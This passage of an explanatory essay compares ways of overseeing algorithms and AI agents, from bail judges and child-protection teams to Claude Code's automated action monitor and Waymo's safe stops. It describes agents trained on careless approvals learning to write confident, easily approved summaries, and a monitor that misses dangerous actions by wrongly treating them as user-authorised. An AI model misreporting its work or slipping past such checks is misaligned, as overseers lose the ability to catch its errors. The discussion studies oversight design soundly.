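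Some combinations of people and AI improve outcomes, even though the average combination makes them worse. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. The update also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With that feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when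 the AI explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study had deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. A hospital could still tell nurses what happened to the patients whose scores they rejected.

These averages are an incomplete guide for an operator whose job is to stop rare disasters. They mostly count all mistakes equally, and a check can lower average accuracy while preventing the few errors that matter most. The "better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation has to know beforehand which one will be better.

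### Judges and child-protection teams

Field studies in different places disagree on whether overrides improve outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people as each judge did. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random.

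The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but they gave more weight to relevant facts that the algorithm ignored, such as drug use and ability to pay bail. They were also less swayed by other cases. After hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer people for some time, but the stronger ones did not.

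*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation on bail. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the tool automatically would have made them worse, largely by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. The trial covered only one judge, who may have been as good as the top tenth of judges in the other city.

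A larger trial in child protection is more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reported families. The score resembled the one in Allegheny County, and the teams were free to ignore it. Children in families whose scores the teams could see later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, but they estimate that the teams probably did better than it would have. About five people discussed each family, and they had details of the current allegation that the algorithm lacked.

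Like the successful judges, these teams added information that the algorithm did not have. Such information is a better reason to expect good overrides than seniority or a formal right to disagree.

### Rules that excuse bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a human check can do harm even before anyone overrides the algorithm. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms and found that they rely on people for oversight that most research suggests people cannot provide reliably. The requirement then makes a poor algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when the algorithm fails, the person who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame.

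In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any has no purpose. Green argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have kept the score out of the courtroom until the accuracy improved.

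Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm itself, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm work mostly alone on decisions that need little discretion, but would have people decide without the algorithm when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

The child-protection trial counts against the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms, and Green acknowledges that the Allegheny study does too. But both support the demand for evidence, since nobody could have predicted from the policy documents that those workers would do well and most of the bail judges would do badly. Green wants laboratory tests before any use in practice, but laboratory participants usually lack the records and colleagues that these social workers had, so such tests might reject a tool that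 would have worked.

### Rebuilding agents around the person overseeing them

Mitchell and colleagues agree that current oversight works badly, but they want to repair it. They argue that somebody has to supervise an AI agent while it runs, because nobody can test every sequence of actions it might take. They say supervision is difficult because agents present their work in a form and at a pace that suit the software. Users have to approve a stream of small steps without a clear view of the whole.

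They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve actions without reading them, and developers treat those approvals as successes and train the next version on them. The agent then gets better at writing confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes users even less careful. This training lowers c in the formula.

Their remedies include having the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, limiting what it may do without permission, rotating staff, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Employers could also measure c directly by planting known errors and seeing how often reviewers catch them. They could measure f by recording how often reviewers reject correct work.

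Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and it can distort what it measures. A reviewer who knows the employer tracks overrides might reject a few good outputs to look attentive, which would raise f.

Usage data from Claude Code offer some support for having people review larger units of work. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run single commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Plans may contain more to object to, so the gap doesn't prove that people review them more carefully. Most of the proposed remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them together on agents.

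Mitchell and colleagues argue that training AI on human approval can't solve the problem if the people approving have stopped paying attention. This is their answer to the objection that the effort is wasted because better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.

### Automated monitors and safe stopping

Others would have software do the routine checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over approvals.

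Anthropic compared this monitor with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the monitor stopped 937 (89%). The monitor missed only six of the commands that the testers stopped, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

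The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they were probably less careful than a programmer protecting a company's live database. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when people let it run longer. But the difference is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with other research on attention.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the monitor blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions (f = 0.004) and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted (c = 0.83). These values put the break-even point at about 0.5%. A needless block also does little harm, because the agent usually finds another route. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A person who knows what they meant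 by "clean up the PR" has an advantage in such cases, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

Driverless cars are designed to stop safely instead of relying on a person to take over. In 2013 Waymo, then Google's car project, tested a system that expected a person to take over in difficult situations. Engadget's *Waymo cars won't ask for human help during emergencies* (2017) reports that the testers napped, put on make-up and used their phones. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes a statement in which the company concluded that a better system would only make people trust it too much. Waymo dropped the handover and designed its cars to stop on their own, a fallback that Waymo (2020) calls a "minimal risk condition".

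Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens. Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop, because a car that pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not creates a new hazard. During the San Francisco power cut, many cars did this at once. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe stop at all.

Waymo's cars still request help from people, and a wrong answer can cause a car that correctly stopped to drive on, as happened with a school bus in Austin.

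### Surprises

Resilience engineers object that monitors and safe stops only cover the failures their designers thought of. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make this case for power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. AI systems can handle variation that resembles their training data, but a crisis may spread from one network to another in ways that no data represent. People can reinterpret the situation and improvise. They concede that stress and overload also impair human judgement, so they favour a mixture of automated and human control. Sharma and Pursiainen would have software balance the load on a grid, which must happen within milliseconds, too fast for a person. People would approve high-consequence steps in restoring service and set the priorities in a disaster.

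The formula can also account for days when the AI performs unusually badly. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time on ordinary days and 30% on bad days, perhaps because a data feed has broken. The operator from the first example raises the error rate from 1% to 1.39% on an ordinary day but cuts it from 30% to 12.7% on a bad one. Even with all errors counted equally, the check reduces total errors if more than about one day in 45 is bad. An organisation that estimates the AI's error rate from a few quiet months will leave out the days when its operators are most useful.

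The example probably understates the value of operators. An operator who sees a third of the outputs going wrong can stop using the system and warn others, which prevents far more harm than correcting outputs one at a time. But the operator has to notice the problem first. The Allegheny screeners corrected many individual scores but apparently did not discover that the data were faulty.

### Which job should people have?

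Each position gives people a different job:

| | Routine outputs | Exceptions | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | People check them only if tests show that this helps | People make decisions that need discretion | Agency leaders answer for the harm, and may have to drop the system |
| Mitchell and colleagues | People review work in batches, with approval for consequential steps | The agent asks when a decision needs human judgement | Reviewers audit past decisions and change the process |
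| Automated monitoring | Software checks them | People step in when the monitor keeps blocking or a machine is stuck | People repair the damage |
| Resilience engineering | Depends on the risk and the time available | People handle events outside the plan | People improvise and restore service |

The choice is harder than it looks from the table because the jobs depend on one another. A programmer who no longer reviews ordinary changes will know less about the code when the monitor flags a problem. Employers can replace some of that practice with drills and unaided work, but they have to pay for time that the automation was supposed to save.

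Operators who handle only exceptions also depend on something to identify those exceptions. A nurse who sees only the patients a dashboard flags will miss any patient it wrongly marks as low-risk. Catching such errors requires either a monitor with different information or a person who sometimes checks outputs that appear to be fine.
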